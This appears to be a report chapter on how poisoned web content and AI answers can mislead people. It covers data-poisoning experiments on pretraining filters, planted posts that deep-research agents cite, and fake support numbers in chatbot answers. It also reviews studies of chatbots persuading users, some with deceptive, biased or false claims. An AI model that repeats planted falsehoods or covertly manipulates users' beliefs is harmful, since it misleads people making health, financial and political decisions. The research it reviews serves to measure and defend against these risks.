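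Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, compared small models of their own that had seen propaganda with copies that hadn't. An audit of commercial chatbots can't make this comparison. They first estimated how often text in a public comment section would end up in pretraining data, since anyone may be able to write there.

They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They didn't post anything on real websites. Instead, they replaced comments in saved copies of the pages with short planted questions and answers, then ran the copies through the software that prepared a large open training set called Dolma 3. The software first extracts the readable text from a page, and 71.9% of the planted comments survived this step. It then filters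 out unsuitable pages, and 5.5% of those that had got that far remained:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The filters assess each page as a whole and remove it for reasons such as repetition, poor quality or being in the wrong language, so a page that passes is no more likely to be true than one that fails. They did not detect that the planted text was false. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, only slightly more often than pages with planted text.

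The 0.13% is the chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page would succeed. Graf and colleagues compare it with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is misleading because planted comments would outnumber Wikipedia articles only if someone tried every page in the archive. The estimate may be too high, since some sites that display comments block automated posting, and it applies to only one developer's filters. A low chance per page is still not fully reassuring, because Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share.

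Some developers have a model rewrite text before training on it. In a separate test, this removed most of the signal from planted gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the false claims kept their meaning. An opinion written in ordinary prose looks like the text developers want to keep.

The researchers then trained models of five sizes on text in which planted comments favoured one company over a rival, such as Pfizer over Moderna. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the chosen company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. A model trained without the planted comments did so a little over half the time. The table shows the increase, in percentage points, when planted text made up 0.1% of the training data. The third column shows the increase that remained after instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches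 a model to answer questions and follow requests.

| Weights in the model | Increase after pretraining | Increase after instruction tuning | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Pretraining made models of every size favour the chosen company, but instruction tuning removed much more of the effect in the larger models. The remaining increases of 0.9 and 2.6 points could be chance, because they are small and the test used only 20 pairs of sentences for each pair of companies. With a hundredth as much planted text, the initial effect was smaller, and the largest model kept about a fifth of it, or 2.3 points.

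This is mildly good news, because commercial models are far larger than any of these and all go through later training. But Zhang, Rando and colleagues, whose company comparisons Graf's team borrowed, still found planted beliefs after later training in models of up to 7 billion weights. They used different training text and a different later stage from Graf's team, so size alone evidently does not determine whether planted beliefs survive. Neither team tested a model as large as a current commercial chatbot.

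### Posts that reach AI through a live search

A planted comment may take months to affect a model through training, whereas a chatbot that searches the web can find a new page within days. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested this on ten commercial services, including ChatGPT, Google AI, Perplexity, DeepSeek and Kimi. They invented a concept and posted articles about it on public websites that the services often cite. Eight of the ten services cited the articles within seven days.

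The researchers included distinctive details in their posts so that they could recognise those details in chatbots' answers. For the service and topic where the effect was strongest, the details appeared in 65.7% of later answers. A citation alone would be weaker evidence, because a chatbot can cite a page without using its content.

An invented concept is a perfect data void because nothing else on the web mentions it. The search has nothing better to return than the planted material, and the model has nothing to compare that material with. The experiment therefore can't show what would happen to a false claim about the flu vaccine, which would compete with thousands of genuine pages. Liu and colleagues do not claim that anyone could reliably manipulate answers on any subject this way.

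Their survey of citations helps explain why a single post can matter. Across 17,211 citations, each service's 20 most-cited sites received between 20.5% and 70.8% of its citations. Of 22 publishing platforms connected with frequently cited sites, 15 made it fairly easy for a new user to open an account and post. A chatbot may therefore have relied on a few sites where almost anyone can post, even when it appears to have searched the whole web.

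In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) of Cornell Tech found the same concentration in "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write a long report with references. They asked three open-source agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software, restaurants and cryptocurrency investments. For nearly every topic, the same Reddit threads, videos or other user-generated pages came up for several questions.

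They then simulated an attack without changing the live web. Their software intercepted the search results and added a short recommendation for an invented product or business to one page per topic, but only when the agent's search had returned that page.

| Agent | Altered page came up | Report named the invented product, if the page came up | Report named the invented product, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
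| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 38–51% for "generated reports", but this counts only the runs in which the altered page came up. Across all runs, the range is 22–37%. When the agents read whole Reddit threads instead of short search extracts, and the researchers altered three pages per topic, the invented product appeared in 18–31% of reports. In that setup, the planted text made up at most 4% of what the agents retrieved.

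The variation in results between subjects supports the data-void explanation. For questions about weight-loss supplements, searches never returned the altered page, probably because they mostly returned health authorities and similar sites. The models also repeated some recommendations more often than others. When the altered page came up, the invented alternative to a motoring association appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the agent, while the invented cryptocurrency appeared in 0% to 30%.

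All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Zhang and colleagues did not attack commercial agents because that would have required publishing falsehoods on the live web, so they could only compare the agents' citations on the same questions. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations in reports from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in those from OpenAI's equivalent, so the two products may differ widely in how exposed they are to planted falsehoods.

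After a draft of the paper became public, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements acknowledged that people were already trying to plant claims there for AI to find, and at least one community changed its moderation. The paper gives no count of the planted posts or of any AI answers they affected. To estimate the possible damage, Zhang and colleagues adapted 460 questions from such communities, mostly about substances with little good evidence behind them, and simulated one altered page. The page came up for 22% of the questions, and the AI agent recommended a non-existent supplement in answer to 10%. A real attacker would presumably promote a product that people could buy.

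Newer models may be more careful. The marketing agency Fractl placed an invented company alongside five real competitors in simulated search results (ConsumerAffairs, 2026). Six of nine models recommended the invented company in 94% to 100% of runs. The newest, Claude Fable 5, was the only one that consistently left it out and explained that it could not verify that the company existed. The simulated results always included the invented company, whereas a real search might not return it.

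### Fake numbers for customer support

Fraudsters have used the same weakness against real people. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026) reported in September that Israeli security researchers had discovered a campaign they called Dark Sourcery. Its operators publish many posts, reviews, PDF files and imitation support pages that give false contact details for well-known companies. ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews sometimes present these details as genuine. A traveller who wants to change a flight may then phone a fake call centre, where an agent asks for card details or charges far more than the airline would.

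The researchers found that fraudsters had imitated 374 brands in such attacks, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Wells Fargo. That figure does not measure how many AI answers contained a false phone number, how many people called one or how much money they lost. According to Gizmodo, another security company, Aurascape, had already reported fake support numbers in answers from Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews.

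Because nobody had hacked the models, it was unclear who should fix the problem. Google told the researchers that such misinformation was outside the scope of its programme for reporting security flaws. OpenAI closed the researchers' report because the results were not consistently reproducible, as a language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next.

A false answer that appears only some of the time can still mislead many people, and a quick test can easily miss it. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, repeated answers to the same question disagreed about a false claim in 3% to 4% of comparisons for three of the chatbots and in 17% for Gemini. If a chatbot gives a false phone number in one answer out of seven, a tester who asks once will miss it about 86% of the time, and one who asks 20 times will miss it about 5% of the time.

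## How far AI answers change what individuals believe

A false answer affects public opinion only if people believe it. Researchers have measured how far AI changes beliefs in experiments with tens of thousands of participants, but most of these used chatbots instructed to persuade. No known experiment has had members of the public use an organisation's real chatbot after it was poisoned, so estimates of that risk have to rely on experiments that only partly resemble it.

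### How researchers measure persuasion

Suppose researchers recruit 2,000 people and assign half of them at random to the health agency's ordinary chatbot. The other half use a copy that gives a false warning about the flu vaccine. Before and after, everyone rates how safe the vaccine is in pregnancy, from 0 to 100. Both groups start at an average of 70. The group that got the false warning drops to 64, while the comparison group rises to 74 because the ordinary answers are reassuring. The persuasion effect is the difference between the two groups afterwards:

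64 − 74 = −10 points

Without the comparison group, the researchers would have seen a drop of only 6 points and missed the reassurance that the false warning had displaced. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything but the chatbot, so any remaining difference comes from the chatbot or from chance. How much chance matters depends on the size of the groups. If people's ratings typically vary by about 25 points, the margin of error on the effect is roughly

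2 × 25 × √(2 ÷ number of people in each group)

This is about 2 points with 1,000 people in each group, but about 14 points with 27 in each, which is larger than most effects researchers have reported.

A 10-point effect is an average change, not the share of people who changed their minds. Everyone may have moved by 10 points, or one person in five by 50. It also reflects only what people believed when they were asked. To find out whether the change lasts, researchers have to ask the same people the same question weeks later, which many don't do.

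### Students who used an altered system

The closest tests used systems that the researchers had altered themselves. In *DiscourseFlip* (2026), college students asked a RAG service four rounds of questions about Joe Biden and four about the basketball player LeBron James. The team measured opinions before and after, unlike Chen and colleagues in their test of 54 readers. Students who used an unaltered system barely changed their views. Among those who used the altered one, 52% moved towards the side the researchers had chosen, and the average shift was 23% to 24% of the scale. If that average covers only the students who moved, the average shift across the whole group was about half as large.

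Another group used the altered system and was asked to look for manipulation. Only 22% correctly named Biden as its target, and 7% named James. Many others suspected manipulation but attributed it to the wrong subject. The paper calls the manipulation largely imperceptible, which is too strong for Biden, since about three-quarters of the students thought something was wrong with the answers about him. Some of their suspicions may have been false alarms, however, because they had been asked to look for problems and no group did the same task with a clean system. The experiment had 81 students, about 27 per group, so its figures are very uncertain.

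### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

Much larger experiments have tested chatbots that argue openly for a position. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 UK adults to discuss 707 political issues with 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. People in the comparison group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive conversations shifted agreement by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

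Giving the models personal information so that they could tailor their arguments to the individual added less than half a point, although many people worry about this kind of persuasion. Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing used to train them. Extra training aimed at persuasion made more difference, raising the effect by up to 51%. Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective of the eight strategies tested, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points.

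Many of those claims were false. The researchers used a language model to check 466,769 of them, after comparing its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% as accurate, but the share fell when the chatbots were told to use a lot of information. For one version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, which had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

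Hackenburg and colleagues did not find that lies persuade better than the truth. Once they controlled for the total number of claims, chatbots that made more false claims were no more persuasive. Telling one model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. False claims are more likely a by-product of making so many claims. Still, participants seem to have found false claims about as convincing as true ones, which is worrying for anyone defending a chatbot against data poisoning.

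In a companion study published in *Nature* on the same day in December 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots on voters before three national elections. Each participant exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one candidate. The table gives the effects on people who initially opposed that candidate, as reported in Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026). The last column comes from The Star's *Studies* (2025), which quotes David Rand, a senior researcher on both projects.

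| Election | Participants | Movement among opponents, on a 100-point scale | Respondents who switched their intended vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 3.9 points towards Harris, 1.5 towards Trump | About 1 in 25 |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | About 10 points | About 1 in 10 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | About 10 points | About 1 in 10 |

Even the American effect is large compared with that of political advertising, which usually changes vote choice by less than one percentage point, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025). Their paper, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, also reports a Massachusetts test on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, in which the chatbot's effect exceeded 10 points. These differences probably arose because most Americans already had firm opinions about Trump and Harris, while few had thought much about psychedelics.

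As in Hackenburg's study, facts mattered most, and chatbots that could not use them were much less persuasive. Chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and that its effect in a real campaign is unclear. Rand also told the news agency AFP that intending to vote a certain way is not the same as doing so.

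*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI changed attitudes more than a group of human persuaders that included four world champions in competitive debating. This later work suggests that the earlier results were not due to unusually gullible audiences or unusually good chatbots.

### Bias that users did not expect

A poisoned chatbot would try to persuade people without telling them. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment closer to that situation. In it, 299 American Democrats and Republicans used a chatbot to learn about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage. Without being told, some got a liberal version, some a conservative version and the rest a neutral one. People mostly used it like a search engine, and 81% of their opening questions asked what the topic was.

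In most comparisons, the biased chatbots moved opinions in the direction of their bias, including among supporters of the other party. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot became more favourable to conservative positions than Democrats who used the neutral one. The liberal chatbot had no extra effect on topics that liberals usually support, because the neutral chatbot also moved both parties in that direction. An assessor who tested for tampering by comparing people's views before and after they used a chatbot could easily mistake a neutral chatbot's ordinary effect for an attack.

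The participants also acted as a city mayor, dividing a budget among four services and then discussing the plan with the chatbot. After talking to the conservative version, Democrats cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal version raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. The chatbots used similar persuasive techniques whatever their bias, but emphasised different considerations, such as security or fairness.

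Among the participants who used a biased version, 54% recognised the bias. They were influenced about as much as those who did not notice it, although the groups were too small to rule out a modest difference. People who said they knew more than average about AI changed their opinions somewhat less on some measures. These results come from one old model, GPT-3.5, and the researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards.

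Biased software that helps people write can also influence their views. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant that suggested text arguing that it is, some had one that argued the opposite, and the rest wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, against 35% of those who wrote alone. Each assistant shifted opinion towards its side by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which researchers usually call a small effect.

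Few of these writers noticed the slant. Of those whose opinion it matched, 10% said the suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose opinion it contradicted. Haste doesn't fully explain the assistant's influence on what people wrote, because those who spent four to six minutes on five sentences still wrote posts that leaned towards its side.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues then ran two further experiments with 2,582 people in total, described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). In the first, suggestions favouring standardised tests in schools moved opinion by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. The effect also appeared among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested text. A plain list of the same arguments had less effect, so writing alongside the assistant probably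 contributed.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded participants' opinions on subjects such as the death penalty weeks before the writing task. They warned some participants before the task that the assistant was biased and told others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in opinion. Williams-Ceci wondered whether a warning has to appear next to the biased text to work.

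Another team has since tested something similar in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), using a chatbot that pushed people towards negative beliefs on eight topics. Participants without help moved 15.3 points in the chatbot's direction, while those who saw notices during the conversation that exposed its manipulative tactics moved only 3.3 points. The experiment differs from the one on writing assistants in too many ways to prove that timing was the reason. The result is promising, but an organisation can show such notices only if its software recognises the manipulation, and a false date in an official-looking document involves no manipulative tactic to expose.

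### Arguments for false claims

Most of the political questions above have no correct answer, but in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied claims that were overwhelmingly false. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about and discuss it with a chatbot, which they randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory.

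| Chatbot | Change in belief after arguments for the theory | Change in belief after arguments against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with instructions to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The figures are points on a 100-point scale. They compare the same people before and after the conversation, without a control group, but earlier experiments of this kind found almost no change in people who chatted with an AI about something else. On average, arguments for the truth had no reliable advantage, but they produced large shifts more often. With the unrestricted GPT-4o, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for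 it.

In the experiments with GPT-4o, participants who heard the case for a conspiracy theory rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger and more informative than did those who heard the case against it. With the unrestricted version, their trust in AI also rose more. Monitoring for a drop in user satisfaction would therefore be unlikely to reveal a poisoned chatbot.

Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 usually argued against a conspiracy theory when the researchers told it to promote one, and belief fell by 14 points. This resistance, like the instruction to be accurate, depends on the model's ability to detect false claims. A model would rarely be able to detect a false opening date for a local clinic.

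Accurate statements can mislead too. In some conversations, GPT-4o promoted a theory using mostly true claims. These conversations still increased belief in the theory because the chatbot picked suggestive facts and left out their context. Checking the accuracy of each sentence would not detect this selective use of facts.

Participants were more cautious about what they would tell others. Costello and colleagues asked some of them to write a mock social media post and say how likely they were to share it. The share who would post in favour of their theory fell by 24 percentage points after participants heard the case against it. The share rose by about 9 points after they heard the case for it from Claude or Grok, but this rise could be due to chance. People's private beliefs may therefore change without much change in what they say publicly.

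The same method can also do good by reducing belief in conspiracy theories. According to Waldron, Rand and others had already shown that conversations with AI do this, even when people think they are talking to a human expert. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to theories about current events.

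### From these experiments to a poisoned answer

Most of these chatbots argued at length, whereas a poisoned chatbot may include one false sentence in an otherwise correct reply. Brevity should reduce the effect, though perhaps not by much. Hackenburg and colleagues also gave some people a single 200-word persuasive message to read. Conversations were 41% to 52% more effective than the message, which implies that the message moved opinion by about 7 points and a conversation by about 10. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) also found, in three experiments with 4,829 people, that written messages alone changed attitudes.

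*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) tested brief AI feedback, which is closer to a routine answer than a 200-word argument is. Its 1,192 participants judged 20 statements as true or false, read the AI's feedback on each one, and could then revise their judgement. Deceptive feedback that included an explanation was more convincing than honest feedback, and it could increase belief in false statements. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) also tested AI answers to factual questions. People changed their minds most after detailed answers in a moderately confident tone, which is how a health agency's chatbot would often write.

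An AI answer probably changes beliefs more when it comes from an official source that people trust. Participants in these experiments talked to chatbots set up by researchers, not to one on the website of an agency they might already rely on for medical advice. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. But the authority of the source may matter less than one would expect. Arguments against conspiracy theories also worked when people believed they came from a human expert, so much of their effect evidently came from their content. None of these studies compared the same false sentence with and without an agency's name.

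Lack of suspicion should also make people easier to persuade. The voters in Lin's experiments expected persuasion and could prepare for it, but the woman asking about her flu jab expects help. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* supports this with an experiment in which ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they perceived it as politically biased. But Fisher's participants were swayed even when they recognised the bias, and a warning did not protect the writers. Suspicion may help only if it gives people a reason to reject a particular claim.

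The effect could be larger or smaller depending on what people already know. If the woman's midwife has told her that the vaccine is safe, one contrary sentence may only puzzle her. But if she has no idea when the clinic opens, she will probably accept whatever date the chatbot gives. The experiments on political attitudes are a poor guide to the second case, because she has no existing opinion to change. Effects were larger on less familiar political questions, which also suggests that people are easier to influence when they know less. Even first-hand knowledge does not fully protect people. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) found that witnesses interviewed by a misleading chatbot for 10 to 20 minutes formed about three times as many false memories as a comparison group.

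People outside a laboratory can check an answer by asking a pharmacist or reading something else, which should reduce the effect. Vargiu and Nai make a similar point about elections, where voters hear many competing messages. But people have to feel some doubt before they check, and a plausible answer from a trusted agency gives them little reason to doubt it. Checking also fails if it leads them back to the altered page.

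Persuasion experiments also have an advantage over real campaigns because they pay participants to engage. Real campaigns must first get people to engage with a persuasive chatbot, which Rand calls "a high bar to clear". A poisoned official chatbot does not have this problem, since its users come to it with a question and want the answer.

The 10-point effect from the political experiments can't be applied directly to a poisoned chatbot. A single false sentence will probably have a much smaller effect on a familiar and contested subject, but readers may believe it outright if it concerns a practical detail they can't easily check.

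### How long a changed belief lasts

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after their conversations with GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. Rand gave AFP a higher figure, around half, for the British participants. In the American election study, about a third of the effect remained after a month.

These follow-ups measure what remains of a single conversation. Someone who consults the same poisoned chatbot every week may meet the falsehood again before the first effect has faded. Williams-Ceci's experiments measured only short-term changes, so they don't show whether the effects of repeated exposure add up. Some decisions also don't depend on a lasting belief. If the woman asks on Monday and cancels her vaccination on Tuesday, the answer has affected her decision even if she would have doubted it later.

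Correcting false claims soon after people hear them can work well. After the unrestricted GPT-4o had argued for a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that it had misled them and had another chatbot rebut its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. Corrections also worked in the experiment with the standard GPT-4o. One participant began 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, was 99% sure after the chatbot had argued for it, and was 10% sure after the correction.

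The writers in Williams-Ceci's experiment kept their shifted opinions after the researchers told them the assistant was biased. Costello's participants were told not only about the bias but also which claims were false and why. The topics also differed, and a mistaken fact is easier to rebut than an opinion about the death penalty. Still, an agency that announces only that its chatbot "may have given inaccurate information" should not expect to correct many beliefs. Costello's team also issued corrections within minutes and had a record of each conversation. An agency that discovers tampering after a month may have neither advantage.

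## From misled users to public opinion

The persuasion experiments measured opinion change among people who had all received the same message. The effect on public opinion also depends on how many people receive the message. To estimate that effect, an assessor needs to know how many people use the system, how many of them ask about the subject, how often the answer contains the false claim, and how much the claim changes the opinion of each person who reads it.

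### The health agency in numbers

Every figure in this example is an assumption. The health agency's chatbot has 100,000 users in a month, and 2% of them ask about flu vaccination in pregnancy. An intruder has planted a false warning in the guidance, and 60% of the people who ask see it:

100,000 × 0.02 × 0.60 = 1,200 people exposed

On a scale from 0 to 100, the warning lowers these people's rating of the vaccine's safety by an average of 3 points. The other 98,800 users don't change their views, so the average shift across all users is

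1,200 × 3 ÷ 100,000 = 0.036 points

The table shows what happens if the assumptions change.

| Change to the assumptions | People exposed | Average shift across all users, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 0.036 |
| 1 million users | 12,000 | 0.036 |
| 20% ask about the subject, perhaps during an outbreak | 12,000 | 0.36 |
| Only 1.25% of those who ask see the false claim | 25 | 0.00075 |
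| Each exposed person shifts by 10 points on average | 1,200 | 0.12 |
| 20% ask, all of them see the claim, and they shift by 10 points | 20,000 | 2 |

With more users, more people see the claim, but the average stays the same because the number who never ask grows in proportion. Doubling any of the other three quantities doubles the average. The share of users who see the claim could vary enormously. It could plausibly be 60% if the intruder altered the agency's main page on the subject, but it was 1.25% in the earlier example of one altered document among 200 equally relevant ones. The 10-point shift comes from the political persuasion experiments and is probably too high for a single false sentence.

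The calculation covers only one month and only the agency's users. If the tampering lasted six months and different people asked each month, it would expose 7,200 people. In a country of 50 million adults, the change in opinion among one month's 1,200 people would move the national average by about 0.00007 points.

Multiplying averages can underestimate the result when the quantities rise together. For instance, a frightening news story about vaccines might send more people to the chatbot and also leave them less sure of their views, so a false answer moves them further. People who ask about a subject may also be less certain about it than the volunteers in a typical experiment.

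A tiny average shift can hide serious harm. The 3-point shift could mean that 72 people moved by 50 points and the other 1,128 did not move at all. If half of those 72 then skipped a vaccination they would otherwise have had, 36 pregnant women would go through the winter without its protection. An opinion survey would not reveal this, because by the formula given earlier, researchers would need nearly 4 million people in each group to get the margin of error down to 0.036 points. The chatbot can also cause harm without changing anyone's opinion of vaccines, for example by giving the wrong opening date for a clinic, so that people turn up on the wrong day.

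### How many people get information from AI

An organisation can count its own chatbot's users from its logs, but the best figures for AI use in general come from surveys. About 10% of people now use AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Only 1% say AI is their main source of news. The chapter is part of the institute's *Digital news report 2026* (2026), for which YouGov surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Much of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from Southern and Eastern Europe. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* reports no rise in Britain or the United States.

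These figures understate how many people might ask a question like the one about the flu jab, because it is a request for information rather than news. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a survey in six countries, found that 24% of people used AI to look for information each week, and 34% used generative AI for any purpose. The second figure was 18% a year earlier, so both are probably too low by now.

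In the 2026 survey, 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. The overall figure of 20% therefore understates trust among the people a poisoned chatbot would reach, since people who distrust chatbots mostly avoid them. Younger people are also more exposed, as 17% of the youngest age group use chatbots for news, compared with 5% of the oldest.

Many users don't check the sources. In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 9% of people used chatbots for news, but only 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through to the original source. More than half of the users don't do so regularly, and the true share may be higher because people tend to exaggerate their good habits in surveys. A third of users ask a chatbot to judge how reliable a news source is, which offers little protection if the chatbot draws on altered material. Wei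 and colleagues add that when an AI agent checks facts by searching the web and using other tools, an error at one step can spread to later steps.

### When one person's answer reaches many

The exposure calculation leaves out everyone who hears the falsehood from another person. An official might ask an AI system a question and put the answer in a report that could affect thousands of people who have never used the system.

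British MPs have documented a case of this, although it began with an ordinary AI error rather than poisoning. In October 2025 a safety group at Birmingham City Council barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban, largely because of what it believed had happened when the club played in Amsterdam a year earlier. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) found that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam came from a query to Microsoft's Copilot. Six days before the decision, a police commander sent the safety group a letter containing some AI-generated information. A later police document cited a match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that never took place.

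The chief constable told MPs in December that the fictitious match came from "social media scraping", and in January that the force did not use AI. Six days later he wrote to correct this. Staff had used Copilot without authorisation and had not told him at first. The safety group had not challenged the claims, although the events in Amsterdam were on public record.

Nobody can say how much the false output contributed to the ban. The police also had genuine intelligence about tension in Birmingham, and the Home Affairs Committee agreed with an inspector that the force had shown confirmation bias, so the police may have been too ready to believe anything that supported their view. But the case shows that officials can use a chatbot's false claim in a public decision and repeat it in evidence to Parliament. The exposure calculation would count a single query as one person exposed.

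Consultants and journalists could spread falsehoods in the same way. For example, an altered answer from McKinsey's Lilli might enter a client's strategy, or a reporter might repeat a false figure from a newsroom's internal assistant. These examples are conjecture, since none of the incidents described earlier led to a report of this kind.

Published text is another possible route. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania to see whether language models would repeat it. In early 2024 they published two blog posts and two preprints, which are research papers that other scientists have not yet reviewed. At least one of the preprints stated that it was made up. By April, Copilot and Gemini were describing the condition as real and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms matched it, according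 to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

*'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India then cited the preprints in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, which retracted their paper after the hoax came to light. The planted text therefore reached both chatbots and a scientific journal. The case doesn't show that the researchers found the preprints through a chatbot, or that information about the disease later reached any model through their paper. Publishers also told Nature that they are seeing more fabricated references in the manuscripts they receive, so false material is reaching journals in other ways too.

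In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe a cycle in which propagandists fill the web with invented discussion and language models absorb it the next time developers train them. They write that this threat "is not theoretical" and cite the Pravda network. But nobody has measured the network's effect on what models learn in training, although Graf's team showed that some planted comments could pass a developer's filters. A break-in at an organisation would complete this cycle only if staff published the false answer, another company collected it, and the falsehood survived that company's training. No one has traced a case through all these steps.

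### Why some researchers fear large effects

Schroeder and colleagues focus mainly on swarms, which are groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities and work towards a common goal with little human supervision. These accounts adapt to people's reactions and vary what they write, so they are harder to detect than older bots that posted identical messages. They could make a fringe opinion look like the majority's by agreeing with one another in many communities. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people's opinions often depend more on what their peers think than on evidence.

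An intruder can poison an official chatbot without inventing people, but part of the argument about invented people still applies. A crowd's average judgement can be better than an expert's if its members make their mistakes independently. Suppose 100 people estimate the risk of a vaccine, and each is typically 20 points too high or too low. Independent errors largely cancel out, so the average is typically wrong by only 20 ÷ √100 = 2 points. If everyone has read the same false answer and it adds 5 points to each estimate, the average will stay about 5 points too high, however large the crowd becomes.

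The same thing can happen on a small scale in an office. Two nurses who separately ask the agency's chatbot the same question may take its matching answers as confirmation, even though both answers came from one altered page.

Hershkovitz extends this concern to governments. Officials and citizens use many of the same public sources, and many AI systems start from the same models and datasets. A single poisoned source could therefore mislead a ministry and the public at once, and neither could easily correct the other. Hershkovitz also warns that the same distortion could reach several sectors without any of them being able to detect it alone. These are reasoned arguments about what could happen, and the memorandum contains no measurements of an effect on public opinion.

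The *Science* article is more cautious than its title suggests. It calls its routes to harm "conditional claims" that depend on how social media companies design and moderate their platforms. It also describes a large propaganda operation that a Russian organisation, the Internet Research Agency, ran on Twitter in 2016. Only 1% of users saw 70% of the operation's content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could overcome the limits of an operation run by people. They may be right, but this is a prediction about future campaigns.

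### Why sceptics expect small ones

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that most fears about AI and elections overlook how hard it is to persuade large numbers of people. A message has to get their attention first, and during an election campaign it competes with thousands of others. Much of the audience for misinformation also goes looking for it. For instance, people who already dislike vaccines are much more likely to visit websites that criticise vaccines. If existing websites meet that demand, extra false content will change little.

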